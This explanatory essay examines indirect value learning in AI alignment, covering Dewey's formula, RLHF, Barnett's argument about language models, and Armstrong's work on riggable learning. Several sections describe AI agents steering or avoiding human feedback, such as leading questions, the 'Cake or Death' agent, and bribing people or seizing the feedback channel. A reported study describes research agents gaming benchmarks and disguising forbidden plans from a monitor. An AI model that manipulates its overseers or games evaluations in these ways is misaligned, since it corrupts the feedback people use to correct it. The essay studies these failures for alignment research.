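# Why greater capability can make indirect value learning more hazardous

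## What indirect value learning is

Indirect value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Designers give a system a procedure for working out what people value and have it act on the result. The alternative, direct specification, is to write the goals or values down as rules, a formula or program code. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed both in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 12 covers ways of giving a machine values, including value learning, and chapter 13 covers what he called indirect normativity, in which the machine also does some of the work of choosing the values.

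A system that understands people better should be better at learning what they value. *Value Learning*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, therefore describes the indirect approach as a technique that improves as capabilities increase. Few other safety methods have this attraction, but whether the approach does improve depends on which capabilities increase and on what the system does with an estimate of people's values that is still partly wrong.

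### From written rules to extrapolated values

The usual example of direct specification is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a blog essay on the book, argues that because humans come to harm all the time, a very powerful robot might decide that the safest course is to put everyone into an artificial coma. A programmer can define "harm" more carefully, but the definition will also contain vague words, and even people who draft ordinary laws have never managed to foresee every case.

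Specifying a goal with a formula works no better than specifying it with rules. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) discusses computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise happy faces, voices and postures, then have a more intelligent system produce as many of them as possible. Soares argues that the more intelligent system would score highest by mass-producing tiny animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. Hibbard's goal counts happy-looking things but includes no information about their size or moral worth, so a system that maximises the count will accept whatever size and moral worth give the highest count. Forbidding animatronics does not help much, because the system still maximises the count and will switch to the next-best method that nobody has forbidden, such as drugs or direct stimulation of the brain. Hibbard later accepted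 the criticism.

Soares classifies this case as direct specification because Hibbard fixed by hand what the machine should count. But the recogniser was to learn from examples what happiness looks like. Directness is a matter of degree, so it is more useful to ask how much of a method people write down and how much they leave the system to work out than to classify it as direct or indirect.

Asimov's laws are at the direct end of the spectrum. Written principles that the system interprets are slightly less direct. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced, developers write principles in ordinary language. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes the training signal as whether the model's output matches the instruction. People still choose the principles, but a model decides what "harmful" covers in a particular conversation.

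Further along, people stop stating principles and only judge examples. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs of a model, such as two answers to the same question, and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any output a score r that predicts how highly people would rate it. The standard fitting method sets the probability that a person prefers output A to output B at 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give A an even chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, then adjusts the original model towards outputs with a high r. The reward model stands in for the human raters, who could never judge every output that the training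 produces. IEAI (2026) lists variants including reinforcement learning with feedback from another AI system, and direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

A system can also learn values from people without anyone having to rate anything. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised in 2000, the system observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. Imitation is a closely related method, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, considers having a system learn good conduct from a moral expert, though someone must first find such a person and recognise them reliably.

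Extrapolated values are at the indirect end of the spectrum. They are what people would value if they knew more, reasoned better or had reflected longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) applies this idea to humanity as a whole, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts it among the early versions of indirect normativity. The system has to find an answer that no living person could give it. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) described the resulting dilemma for designers. They could program a machine to calculate digits of π, but a superintelligence with that goal would probably not be safe. Building one to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition might well turn out favourably, but nobody knew how to code that goal.

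Designers still have to write something by hand, however far along this scale they go. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, explains why with a puzzle about final goals, which are goals that a system pursues for their own sake. Learning means correcting something against a standard, so a system that corrected its final goal would need a further standard, and that standard would be its real final goal. Bostrom's solution is to keep the goal fixed and let the system's beliefs about it change. He imagines a machine whose goal is to realise the values that somebody has described in a sealed envelope. The machine starts with guesses about those values and improves them by learning about the person who wrote the description. The instruction about the envelope never changes, and the designers have to get it right themselves, along with the rules for what counts as evidence about the contents.

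### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey gave the first general formula for such a machine in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He objected to using reinforcement learning as a basis for very intelligent systems because such a system's goal is to maximise its expected rewards, which is not a human goal. He proposed giving the system a pool of possible utility functions instead, each of which assigns every outcome a number, higher for better. The system uses its observations as evidence about which function in the pool is the right one.

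In words, the rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the candidate functions, with each candidate weighted by the evidence for it. In slightly simplified notation, the system picks the action a that maximises

Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵢ P(Uᵢ | h) · Uᵢ(h)

A possible history h is a full record of what the system does and observes, and P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the system takes action a now. The candidates are U₁, U₂ and so on. P(Uᵢ | h) is the weight that candidate i deserves given everything in h, and Uᵢ(h) is how good h is if that candidate is the right one. The inner sum scores one history under uncertainty about values, and the outer sum averages these scores over possible histories.

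This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the rule. A household robot with a free hour faces a desk covered in papers. Under U₁, the owner wants a clear desk, and tidying is worth 10. Under U₂, the owner needs the piles in their current order, and tidying is worth −20. Leaving the desk alone is worth 0 under both. Based on what it has seen so far, the robot gives U₁ a weight of 0.7 and U₂ a weight of 0.3. It can also ask the owner first, which subtracts 1 for the interruption.

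| Plan | Worth if U₁ is right (0.7) | Worth if U₂ is right (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy now | 10 | −20 | 1.0 |
| Leave the desk alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then act (answers right 9 times in 10) | 8 | −3 | 4.7 |
| Ask, then act (answers always right) | 9 | −1 | 6.0 |

If the robot couldn't ask, it would tidy, since the expected score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, but three times in ten it would ruin the owner's filing. Asking first scores much higher, even if the owner sometimes answers wrongly. If the owner answers correctly nine times in ten, a "yes" raises the weight on U₁ from 0.7 to 0.95, and the robot tidies. A "no" lowers it to 0.21, and the robot leaves the papers alone because tidying would now score about −14. The robot asks without being programmed to consult people, because the answer changes the weights and better weights lead to better choices.

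The weights in the formula are the ones that would hold at the end of each possible future, as *Value learners & wireheading* explains in restating Dewey's agent. This gives the system a reason to spend resources on gathering information. It also means that the system's actions help produce the evidence it will use to weigh the candidates, so the rule for interpreting that evidence matters a great deal.

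*Superintelligence 21*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of an owner who keeps commenting that certain actions are "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to value hearing the word as often as possible, by whatever means. A value learner treats the word as evidence of something else, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make the evidence less reliable. A participant in the discussion objected that the owner's comments are the training data, so getting the owner to say "friendly" fits the data as well as being friendly does. This objection applies to a value learner unless its rule for interpreting evidence accounts for such tricks. Dewey's formula leaves that rule to the designers.

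They also supply the pool of candidate functions. Another participant asked why anyone should expect the pool to contain an adequate one. The formula doesn't resolve this either, since it can only redistribute weight among the candidates it starts with. Nor could anyone run it as written. Bostrom conceded that his own version, which attaches the weights to possible worlds instead of histories, is hopelessly intractable. The formula is an ideal, and practical methods approximate parts of it.

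### True values and learned values

V denotes true values, what the people concerned actually value, and U denotes learned values, the system's estimate of V, on which it acts. Both are functions from outcomes to numbers. In Dewey's scheme, U is the weighted average of the candidate functions, and in RLHF it is the reward model's score. RLHF in its usual form keeps a single estimate instead of a pool of candidates, so the score doesn't indicate how uncertain the estimate is. A system trained to maximise that score therefore gains nothing by stopping to ask.

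The gap between U and V is the error in what the system has learned, and it varies by outcome. Before the robot asks anything, its U for tidying is 1. If the owner needs the piles, V for tidying is −20, so the error is 21 points. The error for leaving the desk alone is zero. A system's U can therefore be very accurate on average, or on every outcome that anybody has tested, and still be very wrong for another outcome.

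Systems observe choices, ratings, remarks and corrections, not V itself, and this evidence is compatible with many different values. *The Specification Trap* points out that a person's choice may reflect a deep commitment, a passing whim, social conformity or a misunderstanding of the options, and that the recorded choice looks the same in each case. Treating V as one definite function is also a simplification, since people change their minds and contradict themselves.

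### Inference, search and influence

"Capability" covers at least three abilities that relate to U and V differently. Inference is working out what is true, including what people value. Search is finding plans that score highly. Influence is changing what people believe, want or say.

Inference is the part that reduces error in U. In the table, the expected result rises from 4.7 to 6.0 when the owner's answers go from being right nine times in ten to always being right. A robot that could read the owner's hesitations well enough would get some of that gain even if the answers were no more accurate. But better inference brings U closer to V only if the designers have built the system to revise U based on what it learns. Soares illustrates this with evolution. Humans learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they did not give up contraception. A system may likewise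 understand what its designers meant and have no motive to do it.

Search leaves U unchanged and looks for whatever scores highest on it. Suppose the designers wrote U₁ to measure only how much of the desk's surface is clear, and the owner has agreed to tidying. Shredding the papers clears more surface than stacking them, so it scores 12 where tidying scores 10. U₁ had this fault from the start, but it did no damage while the robot considered only the ordinary ways of tidying a desk. It becomes dangerous when the robot plans well enough to find the shredding option. Much weaker optimisers than a household robot already find such solutions. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift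 radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby machines, a solution the experimenters had not thought of.

Influence acts on the source of the estimate. Suppose the robot can word its question so that every owner says yes, but its rule for interpreting answers ignores the wording and still takes a "yes" to be right nine times in ten. The weight on U₁ then becomes 0.95 whatever the owner wants. By Dewey's formula, the leading question scores 7.6, compared with 4.7 for the honest question. Its real worth, averaged over the two kinds of owner, is 0, because the robot interrupts the owner, learns nothing and tidies regardless. A system might also change what the owner wants, which would change V itself. Soares notes that designers cannot simply forbid a system to affect the people it learns from, because any question affects them in some way.

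Training that makes a system more capable in general tends to improve all of these abilities together, and the abilities overlap. *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, reproduces computer scientist Ernest Davis's criticism of Bostrom. Davis remarks that a machine that was a master manipulator would need a good understanding of what people consider moral. He meant this as a reason for optimism, since such a machine could be told to follow the morality it understands. But a system can use the same model of a person to work out what she values and to predict which question she will answer with a yes.

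## The case that more capable systems learn values better

Davis's remark is a short version of the usual argument for indirect value learning. Set out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. What people value is a fact about people, although it is too complicated for anyone to write down.
2. More capable systems learn complicated facts more accurately, including facts that nobody can write down.
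3. Designers can give a system the goal of bringing about whatever people value, so that it acts on its current estimate U and revises U when it learns more.
4. A system with that goal does better by people's true values V as U gets closer to V.

If all four hold, the system serves people better as it becomes more capable. A system with a hand-written goal gets no such benefit, because the goal contains the same mistakes however much the system learns. Designers of a value learner can accept some mistakes in U at the start, provided the system later corrects them.

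The household robot shows how accuracy turns into better results. Suppose the robot gets the right answer from its owner with probability p. If it asks and then does what the answer indicates, its expected utility is

0.7 × 10p − 0.3 × 20(1 − p) − 1 = 13p − 7

The first term is the gain when the owner wants a clear desk and the robot tidies it. The second is the loss when the owner needs the piles and the robot tidies anyway, and the final 1 is the penalty for interrupting. Tidying without asking scores 1, so the robot asks whenever p is above 8/13, or about 62%, and every further percentage point of accuracy adds 0.13. More generally, a system that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at evidence it can get without a penalty, because it can always ignore that evidence. But the robot calculates the expected gain with its own probabilities, and the gain is real only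 if it interprets the answers correctly.

### Why learning and ethics might improve together

Bostrom argued for indirect normativity because people may well be mistaken about what is worth wanting, so they should leave part of the intellectual work of choosing values to a superintelligence, which would be better at it. He also thought that nobody could write the values down. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes his observation that a programmer would have to define "happiness" all the way down to mathematical operators and addresses in computer memory. Petersen adds that even "maximise paperclips", the goal of Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips, is too vague to program, since it leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long. A system with any moderately abstract goal has to work out such details for itself.

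Soares suggests teaching a system values the way people teach one to recognise cats in a video, by having it learn from examples, because nobody can write a rule that picks them out. The examples will never cover everything that matters, so the system has to ask about what they leave out. Soares imagines a learner that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another week asking about elevation, and asks whether happy-looking figures need brains only after its programmers have lost interest. A system with a good enough model of humans could work out that they care more about the brains than the wind. Greater capability is a clear advantage here, though Soares warns that designers would still have to make the system use that model in exactly the right way.

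Petersen argues that learning can do more than supply knowledge, because a system that learns its final goal has to reason about that goal, and ethical considerations can enter that reasoning. He proposes coherence as the standard, which means fitting together the system's beliefs, its plans and the possible readings of its goal while treating all of them as open to revision. Coherence also applies over time. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a character called Hortense doesn't care about any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save on anaesthetic, but she knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. An agent that plans well can't be in this kind of conflict with its future selves. Petersen grants that coherence may not be enough, since a perfectly coherent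 Caligula could aim to maximise suffering, so he also relies on certain further beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to hold. He concludes only that ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allowed.

In 2020, the philosopher Peter Railton gave a psychological argument that, according to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, drew on evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If learners develop sensitivity to evidence and to moral considerations together, designers could not easily remove the moral sensitivity from a highly intelligent system without damaging its general problem-solving.

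The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a version of this argument in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. His Value Learning Thesis concerns a system that grows from below human-level intelligence to human level while people consistently teach it human values in real situations. He thinks such a system will very probably come to hold those values, because holding them is simpler than faking them, just as telling the truth is simpler than maintaining a web of lies. But the thesis assumes that the system has little computing power beyond what it needs to satisfy its teachers. A more capable system may have plenty to spare, so Goertzel's reason could weaken as capability increases. He offers a separate thesis for superintelligence, which is that an AI that starts with human values and improves itself cautiously should end up with much the same range of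 values as humans who improved themselves cautiously. He expects those values to be radically different from today's, and this doesn't worry him.

Goertzel was responding to Richard Loosemore, who had argued from an AI's record on ordinary requests. Suppose an AI has stacked blocks, switched off lights and discussed a sonnet as people intended. If people then asked it to maximise human happiness and it put everyone on a dopamine drip, it would be ignoring so much of what it knew about human intentions that it should already have failed much simpler tests. This is a good argument against expecting a capable AI to take every instruction absurdly literally. It is weaker against an AI that pursues something closely correlated with what people want, such as their approval, because that AI would pass the simple tests too.

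### Barnett's argument about language models

Most of these authors wrote before any machine could discuss everyday moral questions sensibly. OpenAI's GPT-4 could, and Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this ability should make people more optimistic about alignment. He aimed the essay at Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

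Barnett separates understanding human values from providing a function that people can use to evaluate outcomes. An AI that only understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly when asked, and Barnett thought it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as reliably as an average person. He also thought people could soon ask a successor whether any given outcome was good and treat its answers as an adequate "human value function". He quotes Soares's earlier statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and concludes that this part of the problem turned out to be easier than MIRI had expected. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

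Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of. He said the difficulty was in shaping what the system prefers, and that the complexity of human values mattered because a complicated target is harder to get into a system's preferences than a simple one. Barnett answered that he had never claimed Yudkowsky thought prediction would be hard. A participant in the discussion then put Barnett's point more sharply, saying that the target no longer takes long to describe because a programmer can write a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. A critic objected that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Barnett's defenders replied that a person on the phone would be slow, less intelligent than the system and ignorant of the details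 of its decision, whereas a language model built into the system would have the same information as the system.

The defenders have a point about timing, because designers can now use the human concepts an AI has learned in training it further. They could not have done so if the AI had learned those concepts only on becoming superintelligent. But Barnett's standard is the judgement of an average person, and a function that does well on questions people usually ask could still do badly on the unusual outcomes a powerful system might bring about.

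### What current models know about human values

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared three large language models with nearly 700 human annotators. The annotators had marked which moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) appeared in more than 100,000 tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. They often disagreed, so there was no agreed set of correct answers. The study used a statistical model to estimate the likely right answer for each text and the reliability of each annotator, and treated each language model as one more annotator.

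The models usually ranked in the top quarter. On average they missed 19.4% of the moral content, while people missed 52.7%. The models saw moral content that wasn't there in 16.1% of cases, compared with 10.1% for people. Giving both error rates equal weight, the models were about 82% accurate and the people about 69%. But DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the bottom at judging whether a Reddit comment had any moral content at all, although that group had only six human annotators. A model can also recognise that a tweet appeals to fairness without knowing what its writer wants.

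Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover. Models' free-form answers had covered only about 60–75% of the points. Zhu and Lazar suspected that the format was to blame, since no sensible answer mentions everything, so they asked models to write checklists too. Another model then judged how much of the philosophers' content appeared in them. The results for 100 dilemmas were:

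| Models | Philosophers' content covered by the model's checklist | Score of the model's free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 83.6–89.0% | 68.2–71.9% |
| Four small models | 81.2–86.2% | 53.5–58.4% |

Model size made very little difference to checklist coverage. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6%. In free-form answers, the frontier models led by about 15 points on average. These results support Barnett by suggesting that models acquire the relevant concepts early and with little compute. They give less support to the premise that further capability improves U, because the small models already had nearly all of the knowledge on this test and the larger ones mainly used it better. The checklist format may also inflate scores, since a long list is more likely to include any given point. Zhu and Lazar also cite Shaw and colleagues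 (2026), who found that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

Other evidence on size is mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave a moral questionnaire to models from most major developers and compared their answers with those of a nationally representative human sample. The differences between models and people grew as the models became more capable. The more capable models did not necessarily know less about people, because Kirgis asked for the models' own judgements. A model may get better at predicting people's answers while its own answers move further from theirs.

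RLHF depends on how accurately the reward model predicts people's preferences. Stephen McAleese noted in the discussion of Barnett's essay that developers can start a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it should begin with whatever that model has learned. That is a reason to expect larger reward models to be more accurate, but none of these studies measured whether they are. A reward model also learns to predict raters' mistakes, so predicting their choices more accurately brings U closer to V only where the raters choose well.

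### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

The main objection to the optimistic argument is that a system can know what people value without pursuing it, as in Soares's example of evolution and contraception. Dung makes this reply to Railton, defending Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Under this thesis, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips could be the best moral reasoner in the world and still have no motive to adopt a better goal, since changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

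Some philosophers hold that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, this view seems to guarantee that it would be moral. Dung replies that the view is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said "killing is wrong" and then killed everyone, the view's supporters would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, so the view doesn't rule out such a machine. He also points to reinforcement learning, where developers can train the same kind of system to maximise almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could use any reward they chose to train the full range of a superintelligence's abilities. If they couldn't, intelligence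 would put some limits on a system's goals.

Dung's argument defeats the idea that capability alone makes a system good. The optimistic argument doesn't depend on that idea, because it assumes that designers build the system to pursue what people value. Defenders argue that designers can do this because training can point a system at a concept it already has. If pretraining on human writing has already supplied the concept of fairness, for example, later training has to supply only the motivation to be fair, which is a much smaller task than supplying both.

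One participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay measured a goal's complexity by how long its description must be for a system that already has a detailed model of the world. Human values might need an enormous description from scratch but only a short one for a system that understands people. But the same is true of many other goals, such as "what the raters will approve of", which is easy to describe to a system that understands raters. In training, that goal may earn the same rewards as "what people value", and training that selects for high rewards can't distinguish the two until they lead to different actions.

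It is also unclear how anyone could tell which goal a system has. Another participant asked critics how they knew that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them, and argued that developers' success in steering models' behaviour is evidence about the models' motivations. Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubted that a powerful AI would do so robustly. That would require the AI's concern for people to generalise correctly and survive much stronger optimisation, and the AI to have no competing aims.

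### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a large practical test of the claim that training can redirect a model. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the training, working on ten faults one at a time, including deception, seeking power and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. Five agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model or using benchmark data, and excluded any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

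Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1 that it closed, so an improvement from 0.6 to 0.9 counted as 75%. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which meant that a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. Overall scores ranged from 26% to 96%, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

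Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

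The most relevant trial for a value learner used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had brought its alignment score to 65% using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

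These results support the reply about existing concepts. In the main experiments, 74% of the methods drew on text the target model had produced itself, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The models could already produce the better behaviour, and training made it more common. But people chose the ten faults and the tests for them, so the agents never had to find out what anyone valued. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title sensibly limits the claim to well-characterised failures. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

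Some of the agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), some for more than one reason. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data to resemble the benchmarks while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The agents plainly understood the rules they were breaking. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on its score could manipulate the evaluation itself.

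### Four conditions

A more capable system can know more about what people value, and training can make it act on some of what it knows. But it will serve people better as it becomes more capable only if four further conditions hold.

1. The learner does not steer its evidence, whether by influencing what people tell it or by changing what they want.
2. It reads human error correctly, so that it can tell a mistaken choice from one that reflects what the person values, even though the same choices can fit many different preferences.
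3. U stays accurate where the system's plans and reasoning lead, including outcomes unlike any that people have judged.
4. People can still correct the system, which requires them to notice when U is wrong, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and requires the system to let them change it.

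## Shaping the feedback a learner is taught by

A learner can steer its evidence even when people's preferences never change. If the household robot words its question so that every owner says yes, their wishes stay the same, but the robot bases its estimate U on the answer it led them to give. Changing the owners' wishes would be a further problem. When those wishes are fixed, researchers can define the steering exactly, and they have also looked for it in language models.

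### Avoiding an unwelcome answer

An agent that learns facts usually has no stake in how they turn out, but an agent that learns values does, because it already has some values when the learning starts and can act on them while it learns. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) called the resulting manipulation of the learning process motivated value selection and illustrated it with an example based on Eddie Izzard's comedy sketch "Cake or Death".

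The agent gives equal weight to two utility functions, one that counts the cakes it bakes and one that counts the deaths it causes. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which function is correct and adopt the answer. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because that has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while baking a cake has 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks, it considers both answers equally likely, so it expects to bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half. It scores each outcome by the function it will have adopted by then, for an average of (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. This is more than 1.5, so it asks.

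Now suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, the result is one cake, worth 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the weights stay at one half each until the agent hears the answer. So it doesn't ask, and three people die. If the agent instead expects "cake" with probability q, asking is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q, which falls below 1.5 once q passes 75%. Improving only the agent's ability to predict its programmer can therefore stop it from asking. Armstrong adds that if cakes had been the easier option, the agent would have schemed to get someone to confirm "cake".

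The fault is that the agent knows what answer it would get but doesn't let that knowledge affect its weights. Ordinary beliefs don't work like this, since someone who is sure that tomorrow's test will convince her she is ill should already believe it today. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. No action a may change the expected weight of any candidate u:

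E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct)

Under this rule, an agent that is 90% sure it will hear "cake" must already give cake a weight of 0.9. Without asking, it would bake the cake, for an expected value of 0.9. Asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it asks.

Armstrong found a gap in the rule. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easier option or one of the harder, but doesn't yet know whether cake or death is easier. A reliable source is about to tell it that the harder one is right. Because the agent doesn't know which that is, the news doesn't make either one more likely to be right, so both weights stay at one half and the agent obeys the rule. But the news would reduce its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent avoids hearing it. To close the gap, Armstrong requires the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn, such as which option is easier.

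Silence is the simplest way to steer the answers, but Armstrong suggests that an advanced agent could also choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, use ambiguous words or pick hypothetical cases that bring out the response it wants. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the feedback channel and send itself the answers.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

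*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of when such steering is possible. "Online" means that the agent acts on what it has learned while it is still learning. The paper defines a learning process as any rule that takes a complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and gives each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h). This definition is deliberately broad and even covers an agent that writes down its own reward function and then reads it.

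In one example, a child asks either the mother or the father which career to pursue and adopts the answer. The child's career is worth 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor reward function, because it is easier to succeed as a banker. Whether this is real learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

Suppose the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favour. Asking either one then reveals a fact that was settled in advance. The process is uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends only on which world μ the child is in, and the child's probabilities follow from its beliefs about μ:

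P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask. A learning process is unriggable if the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probabilities the agent will end up giving them, is the same under every policy. This process is riggable because the child's policy changes that average.

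Unriggable learning can still be influenceable. If the four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, each parent says "banker" half the time, so the choice of parent doesn't change the average. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child becomes certain that banker is right after asking the mother, or that doctor is right after asking the father. The world is the same in both cases, so no fixed fact about it can make both conclusions correct.

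Armstrong and colleagues show why this matters with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The goal is still a white win half the time and a black win half the time, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and plays to lose.

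Worse, a riggable learning process can lead an agent to give up reward under every candidate reward function. Suppose that asking the mother costs the child 1 under both reward functions. Asking the father is then better by either standard, but the child still asks the mother, because she will say "banker" and the child will score 10 − 1 = 9, against 1 for asking the father. The child would accept any penalty below 9. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy do so.

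Descriptions in ordinary language are a poor guide to which learning processes are safe. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post introducing the 2020 paper, describes an AI facing two guards, one truthful and one a liar, who know whether humans prefer cake or death. Suppose the AI investigates which guard is truthful and adopts his answer once it is certain. This process is riggable, even though it sounds sensible, because an AI that is 99% sure and dislikes the likely answer can stop investigating, or take control of the guard before it becomes certain. Picking a guard at random and believing him is a proper learning process in the formal sense, since the AI learns a real fact about the world, which is what that guard said. But the guard may be the liar, so a process can be uninfluenceable and still bring U no closer to V.

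### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues ran the career example on a small grid. The agent starts between a square with money and a square with a stethoscope. The father is one square away and the mother is two. Money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the first answer it gets, and if it asks nobody, it gives each career a weight of one half. The counterfactual agent follows whatever the mother would have said if asked, which the researchers treat as the correct standard.

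| What the agents believe | Standard agent's expected score by its own reckoning | Its score by the correct standard | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor (riggable) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor (riggable) | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely (unriggable, influenceable) | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely (uninfluenceable) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

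When the mother will say "banker", the standard agent walks to her and back before it collects the money. It can already predict her answer, but its learning process counts an answer only after she gives it. The detour lowers its reward by 0.4, and going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions.

When both parents will say "doctor", the same agent avoids asking them. Its weights then stay even, and it takes the money for a nominal 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the correct standard the money is worth nothing, so the agent ends up with −0.1. By its own score, it did better than the counterfactual agent, which fetched the stethoscope for 0.9. This is the same behaviour as in Cake or Death, but here the program learned it by trial and error.

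In the third case, the agent asks whichever parent is closer. The father's answer is wrong whenever he and the mother disagree, which reduces the true score to less than half the nominal one.

### Learning from what people would have said

The counterfactual agent's method works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the message itself. If it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing the message, because its own message is no evidence of what that person would have written. Formally, designers choose a default policy, work out what feedback people would have given if the agent had followed it, and use that feedback to set the reward function.

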